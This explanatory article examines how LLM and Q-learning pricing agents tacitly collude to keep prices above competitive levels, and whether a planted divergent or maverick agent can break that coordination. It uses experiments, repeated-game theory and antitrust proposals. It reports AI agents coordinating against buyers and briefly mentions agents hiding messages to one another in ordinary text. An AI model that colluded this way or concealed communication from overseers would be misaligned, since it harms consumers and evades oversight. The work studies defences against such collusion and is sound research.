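# Can deliberately divergent agents break unwanted coordination among AI systems?

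## Unwanted coordination among AI agents and the proposal to plant a different one

Unwanted coordination among AI agents occurs when several agents converge on behaviour that harms outsiders or that the people who deployed them don't want. Pricing is the best-studied case. Businesses increasingly let software set their prices, and when several such programs meet repeatedly in the same market, they can end up keeping prices above the competitive level without being told to and without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. Antitrust law mostly prohibits agreements, and here there is no agreement to prosecute. Some researchers have therefore proposed deliberately adding a divergent agent to the market, one whose objective, time horizon, algorithm or fixed rule differs from the others', to disrupt the coordination. Merger control offers a precedent, since authorities try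 to protect mavericks, firms whose aggressive behaviour keeps their rivals from coordinating. How reliably this approach works among AI agents is much less well established than the problem itself.

### Sellers that raise prices without instruction

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first documented unwanted coordination among agents using GPT-4, and in February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Two firms sold competing products for 300 periods, and a separate agent (a large language model that chooses actions from instructions and a record of past rounds) set each firm's price. The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The average price over the last 50 periods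 was 1.79. The competitive price (also called the Nash price), at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, was 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was 1.92.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier experiment in the same kind of market. It used Q-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. These agents also learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, but they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and sceptics doubted that any firm would put up with that. This objection doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained.

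How strongly agents coordinate, however, depends on the wording of their instructions and on the model. In the GPT-4 experiments, one set of instructions repeated that profit came first, and profits ended up close to the monopoly level. Another set mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more units, and prices were then markedly lower, though still above the competitive level. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found weaker coordination. Under the profit-first instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent of runs ended above the monopoly price. Under the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive one. Since some agents coordinate strongly and others hardly at all, a good result on the second kind is weak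 evidence that a remedy works.

### A market with four sellers

Studying a minority of one requires more than two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version of the same market with four, and its numbers are convenient for worked examples. Each seller offers one product and has a marginal cost of 1.00, the cost of supplying one more unit. All four post prices at the same time. Buyers tend to choose cheaper products, but they don't all choose the cheapest. A seller with price p attracts buyers in proportion to e^((2 − p)/0.25), and the option of buying nothing has a weight of 1. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. At the competitive price, each seller earns about 0.08 a round and almost everybody buys. At the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 and nearly a quarter of buyers buy nothing.

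The usual yardstick is the collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly. The two GPT-5.2 sellers had an average profit of 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so their index is 4.90 divided by 11.46, or 0.43. Their median profit was higher, at 29.19, which gives an index of 0.60. The profit units differ from Lee's because the market is scaled up.

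| Prices in the four-seller market | Profit per seller and round | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 | 0 |
| All at 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 1 |
| One at 1.50, three at 2.05 | 0.34 for the cutter, 0.08 for each rival | about 0.5 |
| All at 3.00 | 0.03 | about −0.4 |

The last two rows, which follow from the demand rule, show where the index misleads. Because it averages over sellers, it stays at about one half when a single seller defects and keeps the gain. And it measures profit, which also falls when prices rise so far above the monopoly level that buyers stop buying. A low or even negative index can therefore accompany prices higher than a cartel's. In Lee's markets with four copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the index averaged −0.15 while the average price was 2.62. A claim that a divergent agent "reduced collusion" should report prices as well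 as the index.

### How the high price holds

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay put, it earns 0.34 that round, so the cut would be profitable if the market met only once. In repeated play, rivals can see the cut and respond. If they drop to 1.33 and the cutter has to follow, every seller earns 0.08, which is 0.12 less per round than before the cut. Two such rounds more than cancel the cutter's 0.14 gain, unless it cares little about later profit. Economists measure this with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent values next period's profit relative to this period's. The closer the discount factor is to 1, the more the threat of punishment deters a price cut.

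Calvano and his co-workers tested directly whether their algorithms had learned anything of this sort. They waited until two algorithms had settled on a high price, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both run freely. The other algorithm cut its price in the next round. Both prices then rose back towards the old level, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut left the algorithm that made it worse off over time. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to punish a price cut or to return to the high price afterwards. Adding sellers weakened the coordination but did not end it. The index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

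The evidence that language models actually punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that under the profit-first instructions, a rival's price cut of ten cents was followed by a cut of about one cent in the next round, and under the other instructions by even less. The agents' notes about price wars also seem to have affected their prices. When the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again, it set prices about 0.04 higher. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The swap also removed the agent's other notes, which may have affected the estimates, but that loss would not easily explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The agents seem to avoid undercutting at least partly because they expect a price war, whether or not they have experienced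 one.

High prices can also arise without punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning agents that keep no memory of past play and so cannot retaliate. In their simplest example, two players each hold $2 and choose whether to put it into a common pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is split equally. If g is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2.00 if neither does. If only one invests, that player ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Each player therefore does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does. Yet in simulations with a high g, the agents invested most of the time.

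This happens because each algorithm keeps one running estimate of what investing pays and another of what keeping the money pays, and updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. While both invest, the estimate for investing stays high. Occasionally one tries keeping the money, does well, and raises its estimate for keeping until it exceeds the one for investing. That player switches, the other soon follows, and both earn 2.00. The estimate for keeping then falls quickly. The estimate for investing, which neither algorithm is updating much, still reflects what they earned when both invested, so both drift back to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two algorithms explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on the other's choices, so their errors coincide.

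They also worked out that if the two algorithms start with identical estimates, the cycle can persist only while the rate of random experiments stays below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For g = 1.8 that threshold is about 67 percent, far above the 10 percent used in their simulations. For g = 1.1 it is just under 10 percent, and at 10 percent both algorithms end up keeping their money. The coupling disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

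A divergent agent would have to disrupt these two mechanisms in different ways. If the threat of punishment keeps prices up, a newcomer has to provoke the punishment and continue despite it, or make punishing it too expensive. There is no such threat to overcome when prices stay high because of coupled learning. A seller that doesn't move in step with the others might break the correlation, but so might a better learning rule for the existing agents, which wouldn't require a newcomer.

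### What can differ in an agent

"Different" covers several things that the literature tends to run together, and only some of them amount to a different objective.

The clearest case of a different objective is a seller rewarded for keeping prices down or a program rewarded for exposing coordination. By contrast, an agent with a shorter time horizon still pursues profit but discounts the future more. In the Q-learning markets, the index fell from above 0.8 to 0.16 when both sellers had a discount factor of 0.35. With language models, prompting for a shorter horizon barely changed prices. When Fish and colleagues told both of their sellers that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that phrase, and the agents even mentioned price wars more often. Writing a divergence into a prompt therefore does not guarantee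 divergent behaviour. Both tests changed every seller at once, so neither shows what one impatient seller would do among patient ones.

Agents can also differ in information, algorithm or developer. One agent might see rivals' prices late or only as an average. Another might use a different learning rule, such as a no-regret strategy, which on average and over time does at least as well as the best single fixed action in hindsight. A Google model might also sell against an OpenAI model. All of these agents may still have the same goal, their own profit. There is no obvious reason why such differences alone should restore competition, and in Lee's experiments, mixed markets taken together were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones.

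A seller can instead commit to a fixed rule, such as posting 1.33 in every round whatever the others do. It is not optimising anything, and punishment cannot change its behaviour. Agents that keep to one behaviour like this form a committed minority. If the other three sellers keep coordinating without it, the result is a partial cartel, a group that coordinates while at least one seller stays outside. The outcome depends largely on whether the cartel's members still gain from coordinating.

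### Who has proposed planting one

The most developed proposal comes from antitrust law. *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (Gal, 2023) suggests a "disruptive algorithm" that would charge low, perhaps competitive, prices for a time, as a maverick would. A regulator or a group of consumers would pay one existing supplier to use it. Gal had put forward a version for human sellers in 2001. She prefers a subsidy to having the regulator run the algorithm itself, because the regulator has nothing to sell and no experience of the trade. Each supplier has reason to accept the subsidy, since a competitor may otherwise take both the money and the customers. The government need not announce how long the subsidy will last, and it could auction the role to find out what it costs.

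Gal attaches three conditions: the disruptor must be able to take many customers from its rivals, the products must be fairly similar, and they must stay on the market for longer than the disruptor needs to expand. In Lee's market, the disruptor's effect depends heavily on its capacity. If one seller charges 1.33 while the other three stay at 2.05, the demand rule gives it about 81 percent of all buyers. Each rival's profit drops to about 0.05, less than it would earn under full competition, so the rivals have a strong incentive to cut their prices too. But if the disruptor can serve only one buyer in ten and the buyers it turns away choose among the other sellers, each rival earns about 0.22 at the old price, slightly more than the 0.20 it earned when all four were coordinating. A disruptor that small would help the cartel, at least once the other algorithms had learned its limit.

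Gal also observed that experimenters had until then assumed that every algorithm maximises its operator's profit, and she called for tests with a disruptor in the market. Garra has since run such a test, adding an "active random entrant" to a market of two language-model sellers. The entrant had a stronger effect than Garra's two other interventions, a written warning in the prompt and a deduction from profits representing expected damages. With the entrant present, prices fell below the competitive level, even after Garra recalculated that level to account for a third seller, whose presence alone lowers the competitive price. However, the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in this test coordinated only weakly from the start, and under one of the two sets of instructions their average price was below the competitive level before any intervention.

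Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) offer a broader set of ideas in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. They sort the ways human institutions fight collusion into five groups and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents. Sanctions become penalties in an agent's reward, or limits on its tools and on whom it may deal with. Leniency and whistleblowing become rewards for the first agent to report a scheme. Monitoring and auditing become logs and overseer programs. Market design becomes control over which agents interact and what information each can see. Governance covers documentation, independent oversight and the power to shut a system down.

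*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* proposes divergent agents in two of these groups. Under whistleblowing, it describes peer agents, which take part in the market and earn a bounty for flagging suspicious patterns; shadow agents, which only watch; and adversarial agents, which disturb the environment to see whether the coordination survives. All three have an objective that the ordinary participants lack. Under market design, it recommends a steady flow of newcomers that have not learned the existing arrangement, regular reshuffling, unequal information, and a mix of architectures and developers. These agents may be as profit-minded as the ones they join, and the hope is that their unfamiliarity with the arrangement will disrupt it. The paper argues mainly by analogy with human markets and from other researchers' experiments, so it is more useful as a list of measures to test than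 as evidence that they work.

It also reports a scheme from Banerjee (2023) that needs no planted agent. A platform promises to compensate the first seller that breaks a collusive price for lost revenue, but only if the other sellers then cut their own prices to punish it. Since the platform would cover the losses from punishment, every seller has reason to defect first, and in theory the platform never has to pay. The proposal to plant an agent should be judged against alternatives like this one.

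### What "reliably" would require

A divergent agent works reliably if its effect is large, lasts, survives the other agents' adaptation, and appears in more than one kind of setting. In the four-seller market, a large effect would move the average price most of the way from 2.05 to 1.33. The index would have to fall because of that drop, not because prices had risen above the monopoly level. The divergent agent should be compared with an ordinary seller in its place, since Calvano's results show that adding an ordinary seller already weakens coordination somewhat.

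Duration matters because a short price war can at first look like a lasting end to coordination. In the forced-cut experiment, prices fell at once but recovered within a few rounds, so a study that stopped measuring after three rounds would have appeared to show that the cut worked. A stricter test would continue after the subsidy ends or the planted agent leaves. Adaptation is harder to test. The other agents, or the firms that run them, may learn to ignore the newcomer, wait it out or use it to their advantage, and Idowu and colleagues warn that whistleblower agents in particular invite false reports. An experiment cannot show whether the other agents would adapt if they have no chance to relearn.

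The same authors doubt that one design will suit every setting, and coordination is not confined to shop prices. Fish and colleagues also had two language models bid against each other for an item that both valued equally. The bidders' average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 percent when they stressed that higher bids win more often. A divergent bidder in such an auction would only need to bid close to the full value. It is much less clear what a planted agent should do among agents that hide messages to one another in ordinary text.

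## What repeated-game theory predicts when one seller differs

When all sellers offer the same product at the same cost, game theory gives an exact threshold for how impatient one seller must be to make collusion impossible. If its rivals are patient, that seller must be extremely impatient. When products differ somewhat, as in the four-seller market, even a seller that never cooperates doesn't end collusion among the others, although it can leave them very little to gain from it.

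### The market-share condition

Take n firms that sell an identical product. All buyers go to the cheapest firm, and firms that tie for the lowest price can split the buyers in whatever proportions they like. Suppose the firms collude at a price that yields a total profit of Π per round. Firm i gets a share sᵢ of that profit and has a discount factor of δᵢ. If the arrangement lasts, the firm values its present and future profits at

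sᵢΠ + δᵢsᵢΠ + δᵢ²sᵢΠ + … = sᵢΠ / (1 − δᵢ)

Its alternative is to undercut the others by a cent. It then earns almost all of Π in that round, after which the others drop their prices to cost for good and nobody earns anything. No punishment can be harsher, because a firm can always avoid a loss by not selling. Firm i therefore stays in only if sᵢΠ / (1 − δᵢ) is at least Π, which simplifies to

sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ

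A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 needs at least 5 percent of the market, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 needs at least half. This requirement doesn't depend on Π, so it is the same whether the firms aim for the monopoly price or a price barely above cost. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) goes through the same steps for two sellers.

Since the shares add up to 1, the minimum shares can add up to at most 1:

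(1 − δ₁) + (1 − δ₂) + … + (1 − δₙ) ≤ 1

Rearranged, this condition requires the average discount factor to be at least (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 with four firms. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, established the condition for arrangements that stay constant, and Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, proved that it also covers arrangements in which prices and shares change over time. Below the threshold, every equilibrium is competitive in every round. The firms cannot get around this by giving an impatient firm too little now and more later, because an impatient firm wants a lot of interest on whatever it is owed, and the debts would eventually outgrow the market.

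Only the sellers' average discount factor matters, so a difference between sellers doesn't in itself prevent collusion and can even make it possible. Four firms with a discount factor of 0.7 each need 30 percent of the market, or 120 percent in total, so they can't collude. If a newcomer with a discount factor of 0.99 replaces one of them, the total falls to 91 percent and they can. Anyone planting an agent with a different time horizon would need to know that it is less patient than the seller it replaces.

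### Buying off an impatient seller

Suppose three sellers have a discount factor of 0.95 and together need at least 15 percent of the market to keep colluding. A fourth seller with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the current round and would need the whole market. The minimum shares then add up to 115 percent, so no division works and the price falls to cost. If the fourth seller has a discount factor of 0.2 instead, it needs 80 percent, and the total is 95 percent. As long as it gets at least that 80 percent, the four can hold the monopoly price, and buyers gain nothing from the impatient seller's presence. The other three get less than 7 percent each on average, but they accept because they would earn nothing under competition.

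The threshold in this example is a discount factor of 0.15, and it falls as the other sellers become more patient. If their discount factor is 0.99, the fourth seller's has to be below 0.03. Ordinary business impatience is far too weak to reach this threshold when prices change often, because the discount factor covers only the time rivals take to respond. With daily repricing, a discount factor of 0.15 would mean valuing tomorrow's dollar at 15 cents, whereas a firm that values next year's dollar at only 50 cents still values tomorrow's at more than 99 cents. A designer can write such heavy discounting into a learning algorithm's objective, but a prompt may not be enough to make a language model adopt it.

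Buying off an impatient seller with a larger market share is probably harder for software agents than the formula suggests. Obara and Zincenko assume that firms charging the same price can communicate to divide the market flexibly, but agents that see only each other's prices have no obvious way to arrange an 80–20 split. Taking turns would not work either. The seller with a discount factor of 0.2 would value all its future profits at no more than a quarter of one round's profit, so in a round when it had to sit out, it would gain more by undercutting and taking that whole round's profit. A seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 for waiting its turn to be worthwhile. If buyers instead split equally among tied sellers, each of the four firms individually needs a discount factor of at least 0.75, so a fourth seller at 0.7 would break the cartel. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*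 (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out flexible shares, and in its two-seller model both sellers have to be patient enough.

Human cartels have won over reluctant members by giving them market share. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) describes cartels in beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin in which larger firms agreed to cede share to smaller ones over time so that the smaller firms would join and not cheat. Those firms could talk to each other, but even among human cartels, bargaining problems were a common cause of failure. Andersson cites a survey in which they ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and did more damage than secret cheating.

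Impatience has two opposite effects on a firm's share in such a bargain. An impatient firm needs a larger share to keep colluding, but it is also more eager to settle and so accepts worse offers. In Andersson's model, where two firms take turns proposing a split, either effect can be the stronger one. The firms always agree immediately on the monopoly price and negotiate only over shares. In Harrington's bargaining model, two firms received equal shares whenever both discount factors were above 0.5, however much those factors differed.

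An impatient agent could also lower the price without ending collusion. Obara and Zincenko found that when there are limits on how much each firm can supply, a higher collusive price requires a higher average discount factor. Firms that aren't patient enough on average to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower collusive price.

### A cartel around a seller that never cooperates

If products are identical, a seller that always charges cost and can serve everyone prevents the others from making a profit. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that charges more than its rivals still keeps some buyers, so the other three can still form a partial cartel. The table shows what happens when these three choose the common price that maximises their joint profit, given the fourth seller's price. The figures follow from the demand rule.

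| What the fourth seller does | Its price | Price of the other three | Its profit per round | Profit of each of the others | Average of the four prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the cartel | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 2.05 |
| Maximises its profit in the current round | 1.41 | 1.59 | 0.159 | 0.112 | 1.54 |
| Always charges 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 1.49 |
| Always charges cost | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.050 | 1.30 |
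| Competes, as do the others | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 1.33 |

In the second row, one seller has a discount factor of 0. Such a seller made collusion impossible when products were identical, but here the other three can still charge 1.59, well above the competitive price. The impatient seller undercuts them every round and earns more than they do.

A seller committed to 1.33 does somewhat better for buyers. If the other three competed, they would also charge 1.33 and earn 0.082 each. They can earn 0.099 each by coordinating on 1.55, so they still have a reason to coordinate, but the gain over competitive profit falls from 147 percent to 21 percent. Even with the three coordinating, the divergent agent has a large effect on the average price, which falls from 2.05 to 1.49, more than three-quarters of the way to the competitive level.

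If the fourth seller prices at cost, its rivals compete at about 1.30 and earn 0.047 each. Coordinating raises their price to 1.40 and their profit by about 6 percent, to 0.050. The cartel still nominally exists, but the average price is below the level of ordinary competition. The fourth seller earns nothing, however, and has to serve more than 60 percent of all buyers, compared with 43 percent for the seller that charges 1.33. An agent that can't supply that many buyers would have far less effect.

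A fixed-price seller doesn't make the remaining cartel harder to hold together, whether it charges 1.33 or 1.00. If any price cut by a member leads the three to compete forever after, each member needs a discount factor of at least 0.48 to resist the most profitable cut at either outsider price, compared with at least 0.56 for each of the four sellers in the full cartel at 2.05. Members of the smaller cartel, which charges a lower price, have less to lose from a breakdown but also less to gain from cheating. The fixed-price agent makes collusion less profitable, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the other sellers to undercut each other. Real agents might still fail to find or keep an arrangement worth only 6 percent, especially if their prices fluctuate by more than the gain is worth.

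The partial-cartel prices assume that the three colluding sellers reach their best joint price, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The starting price of 2.05 assumes a perfect four-seller cartel, which few of the AI markets in experiments so far have been, so the fall from it is a best case in that respect.

### Cartels that already have an outsider

Economists studied cartels with outsiders long before algorithms set prices. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) analysed a market where a cartel sets the price and outsiders take it as given. The cartel's members have to restrict their output to keep the price up. The outsiders sell at the same price but keep producing until one more unit would cost them as much as it sells for, so they always earn more than the members. Both groups earn more than they would under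 competition.

Such a cartel can be stable even though every member would rather be outside it at the current price, because a member that leaves shrinks the cartel and lowers the price. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, after accounting for the change in price. They proved that a stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms.

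In their example, the stable cartel has exactly three members whenever the market has at least four firms. With four firms, buyers demand 4(1 − p) units at price p, and a firm spends q²/2 to produce q units. Under competition, the price is 0.50 and each firm earns 0.125. If three firms collude, the price rises to 0.58, each member earns 0.145 and the outsider earns 0.169. A member that left would earn only 0.142, because the price would drop to 0.53. The outsider has no reason to join either, since it would then earn only 0.167.

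In such a market, one seller stays outside the cartel even without a regulator's help. Planting an agent that behaves like a price-taking firm would change nothing, because the other three would collude around it as they would around an ordinary seller. To make a difference, the agent would have to sell more than a price-taking firm finds profitable. In Lee's market, by contrast, a seller that leaves the full cartel earns about 0.159 instead of 0.201 if the others then settle on their best price without it, so no seller would leave by choice. A planted outsider would therefore weaken that cartel. Its operator would also have a continuing incentive to join, which is one reason to commit the agent to a fixed rule.

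d’Aspremont and colleagues assume that members obey the cartel's decisions and don't cheat. Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021), in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, dropped that assumption and applied a repeated game to the American beer market. In their model, the largest brewer, Anheuser-Busch, announces how far prices should exceed the competitive level, and Miller and Coors follow as long as cheating doesn't pay. Two importers, Modelo and Heineken, stay outside and simply maximise their current profit. Modelo even had a plan to gain market share by narrowing the price gap between its beers and the domestic brands. With both importers outside, Miller and colleagues estimate that industry profits were still 17 percent above the competitive level in 2007 and 22 percent above it in 2010.

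They also simulated two mergers, which allows a rough comparison between an outsider and a reluctant insider. If Anheuser-Busch had bought Modelo's American brands, bringing the largest outsider into the coalition, the coordinated markup on domestic beers would have risen by $0.40. The merger of Miller and Coors, which did take place, raised it by $0.50. Coors had been the member most tempted to cheat, so the leader had to keep the markup low enough for Coors to stay loyal, and the merger removed that limit. A divergent agent might therefore restrain prices as much by joining a coalition and resisting high prices as by staying outside it. These estimates come from a model that assumes the brewers coordinated, and they also depend on an assumption about how patient the firms were.

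### Differences that help sellers coordinate

Sellers that differ may also find it easier to agree on who does what. When every seller is the same, each might wait for another to raise the price first, or each might insist on the same concession. A visible difference can settle who goes first or who concedes. Agranov, Kim and Yariv, in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, had people play repeated coordination games and found that even small differences in how much the players discounted the future significantly reduced coordination failures, because the more impatient player got the higher payoff first. Sellers who have to decide whose turn it is to profit face a similar problem, although the experiments did not involve pricing.

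*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 1999) studies firms whose costs vary over time, where each firm knows only its own costs. The cartel earns most if whichever firm currently has low costs makes the sales. A high-cost firm therefore gives up market share now and can expect a larger share later, so it has a reason not to pretend that its costs are low. If there are finitely many possible cost levels and the firms are patient enough, the cartel can earn as much as if everyone's costs were known. The differences in this model are temporary and each firm eventually gets its turn, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that differs permanently and has no interest in being repaid.

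Order of play can also matter. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) models a market in which some firms publish their prices before others. A firm that publishes first gains little from undercutting, because its rivals can respond before it has sold anything. Firms with unequal patience can therefore collude under a wider range of conditions. The impatient firms start with the largest market shares and gradually give them up to the patient ones, which benefits both because the impatient firms care mostly about early profit. If automated sellers can see a divergent agent's price and respond almost immediately, an agent that differs only in being impatient loses its motive to cut its price, though an agent committed to a low price would still do so.

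Ortner models a market in which a leader at least as patient as the other firms organises the cartel to its own advantage. In the long run, each of the others gets its minimum market share of 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor, and the leader keeps the rest. With three or more firms, the leader does best by first serving the whole market while prices climb towards the monopoly level. If costs are zero, the leader has a discount factor of 0.95 and three other firms have 0.9, Ortner's formula gives prices of 73, 81 and 90 percent of the monopoly price in the first three rounds. From the fourth round on, the price is at the monopoly level and the leader keeps 70 percent of the market. Low prices in the first rounds after a new agent arrives could therefore be the start of a cartel.

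Lee interprets part of his results as price leadership. The language model that anchored the market at a high price earned less than partners that priced slightly below it. An agent that reliably undercuts by a few cents may likewise fit into a coordinated market as a follower without disrupting it.

### What makes a seller a maverick

Antitrust authorities usually identify mavericks by traits such as low costs or spare capacity, or by a record of cutting prices. Kwoka (1989), in *The private profitability of horizontal mergers with non-Cournot and Maverick behavior*, defined the maverick by its strategy instead. In his model, firms choose how much to produce, and each has a conjecture about how its rivals will respond if it produces more. The maverick's conjecture differs from the others' and leads it to compete more aggressively. In the model, a merger that eliminates such a firm can make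 the whole market more cooperative.

In an example with invented numbers, three firms have no costs, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each firm expects the others to hold their output steady, the price settles at 0.25 and each earns 0.0625. If one firm, the maverick, instead expects its rivals to cut output by half a unit for every unit it adds, it produces twice as much as each of them. The price then falls to 0.20, and the maverick earns 0.08 while the others earn 0.04 each. If a rival buys the maverick and abandons the maverick's strategy, the price rises to 0.33. If the two ordinary firms merge instead, it rises only to 0.25. Both mergers leave two firms, so the difference comes entirely from the maverick's behaviour.

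Kwoka's model does not explain why a firm would hold such a conjecture. *Endogenous Maverick Behavior* (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020) treats this as the model's main weakness, since other firms in the same market evidently prefer to cooperate. The gap matters less for a planted agent, because its designer supplies the strategy. It matters again if the agent can learn, or if its operator can replace it with something more profitable.

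In the 2020 paper's explanation, a maverick is simply a small firm maximising its profit. A newcomer with lower costs but limited capacity enters a market with one large incumbent. While the newcomer is small, it earns most by selling everything it can produce while the incumbent holds back output to support the price. As it grows, its own sales push the price down, and eventually cooperating is more profitable. In the paper's numerical example, buyers would take 1 unit in total if the product were free, and the cost per unit is 0.2 for the incumbent and 0 for the newcomer. With a capacity of 0.15, the newcomer earns 0.079 as a maverick and 0.071 by cooperating. With a capacity of 0.25, it earns 0.119 as a maverick and 0.131 by cooperating. It switches to cooperating at a capacity of 0.20, when it makes 40 percent of all sales. If it faces two incumbents that compete with each other, it switches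 at 0.08.

This is a problem for Gal's subsidised disruptor, which has to be large enough to take many customers from its rivals. Kwoka and colleagues expect a profit-seeking firm of that size to stop being a maverick. The subsidy would have to outweigh a temptation to coordinate that grows with the disruptor's success. Their model leaves out how the firms would reach an agreement and treats the newcomer's growth as given, so the exact points at which a maverick switches matter less than the general result that growth makes it more likely to coordinate.

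*Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* (Loertscher and Marx, 2021) defines a maverick by its effect on the other firms. The test is whether each firm in a group would be better off joining a scheme to divide the market than competing independently. Kwoka and colleagues describe the procurement setting of an earlier draft, in which the group picks one member to bid for a contract and the others hold back. Each member weighs the chance of being picked against the contracts it gives up. A maverick is a supplier whose presence makes an otherwise profitable scheme unprofitable for the group. Whether a firm qualifies therefore depends on the market, including how strong the remaining competition is, how similar the group's members are, and how much power buyers have.

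If one applies this test to Lee's market, the planted agent isn't a maverick at 1.33, at 1.00, or at any other fixed price, because the other three sellers still gain from coordinating. Sellers of competing products can always earn at least a little more by setting their prices jointly. Lowering the agent's price from 1.33 to 1.00, which equals cost, only shrinks that gain from 0.017 to 0.003 per seller per round. If coordinating costs the others more than they gain, for example because they lose profit while they search for a common price, the agent does count as a maverick.

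## What theory predicts when one agent simply learns among strategic ones

An agent can diverge even if it seeks profit like the other sellers and doesn't fix its price. It could learn from past rounds which price earns the most, without making threats or responding to them. In a market where many sellers offer the same product, one such learner can lower the price considerably, provided the others don't adapt to it. If they do adapt, or if there are only two sellers, the price can stay high.

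### Why the price doesn't have to collapse

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market in which N sellers with no costs set prices between 0 and 1. In each round the cheapest seller serves all the buyers, and sellers that tie split them equally. Buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to 1, so a cartel earns the most by charging 1, while competition drives the price close to 0. The market price is the lowest price offered in each round, averaged over all rounds. Since the sellers have no costs, it equals their average combined profit per round.

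The sellers' strategies start in equilibrium, so none of them could earn noticeably more over the long run by changing strategy. Then one seller switches to a no-regret strategy. Its regret, the average profit it missed by not charging the best single price throughout, shrinks towards zero over many rounds. Collina and colleagues had in mind people who set prices by hand, as in laboratory markets that mix humans and algorithms, but the mathematics also applies to a planted program.

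One might expect a learner to make the cartel collapse. Suppose four sellers charge 1, earn 0.25 each, and threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone cuts its price. The learner eventually tries a lower price, the others carry out their threat, and the market price falls to 0.

But a milder threat is enough to stop strategic sellers from cutting their prices. The sellers can threaten to charge 1/N, which is 0.25 with four sellers. A seller that cuts its price then gains once, and afterwards can earn at most just under 0.25 a round by undercutting the others, which is no more than it earned in the cartel. The learner cuts its price anyway, because it doesn't consider how others will respond. It settles just below 0.25 and serves every buyer, so it earns about as much as before and the other three earn nothing.

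A random punishment can keep the price higher still. Suppose only one seller punishes the learner, while the other two stay at 1. The punisher draws a new price each round, and the chance that its price is above p is 0.25/p for any p from 0.25 up to but not including 1. It charges more than 0.50 half the time and exactly 1 a quarter of the time. A learner that charges 0.50 sells in half the rounds and earns 0.25 on average. If it charges just under 1, it sells in a quarter of the rounds and still earns about 0.25. The learner earns the same average amount at any price in this range, so a tiny change in the odds can make a price just below 1 its best choice. Buyers then pay 0.60 on average.

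For N sellers, the same construction gives a market price of (ln N + 1)/N. The construction works only if a single seller punishes. If all the others drew random prices, buyers would pay the lowest of them, which would usually be much lower than a single seller's random price. In the four-seller example, the punisher earns about 0.35 a round, more than the 0.25 it earned in the cartel, so it has little reason to stop punishing.

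### How far one learner pushes the price down

Collina and colleagues proved that the price cannot stay much higher than this if the learner replaces a seller that earned no more than the median profit. The proof starts from what the learner earns. Suppose its profit averages c per round. Had it charged some fixed price p throughout, it would have sold in every round in which its rivals' lowest price was above p. Because the learner has no regret, that fixed price could not have earned more than about c. The rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed p in at most a fraction c/p of the rounds. Adding this up over all possible values of p gives

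average market price ≤ c × (1 + ln(1/c))

The price is at most 0.60 if the learner earns 0.25, and at most 0.33 if it earns 0.10. So whenever the market price is high, a no-regret seller earns a substantial profit, however many competitors it has.

In equilibrium, no seller in a cartel can gain by switching to another strategy, including a no-regret one. If a seller earns 1/N in the cartel, the others' threats must therefore hold it to about 1/N after it switches, and they can do that to a no-regret learner only by letting the price fall. The proof uses no other property of equilibrium, so it also covers AI agents that don't play optimally, as long as their owners wouldn't gain by replacing them with a no-regret strategy.

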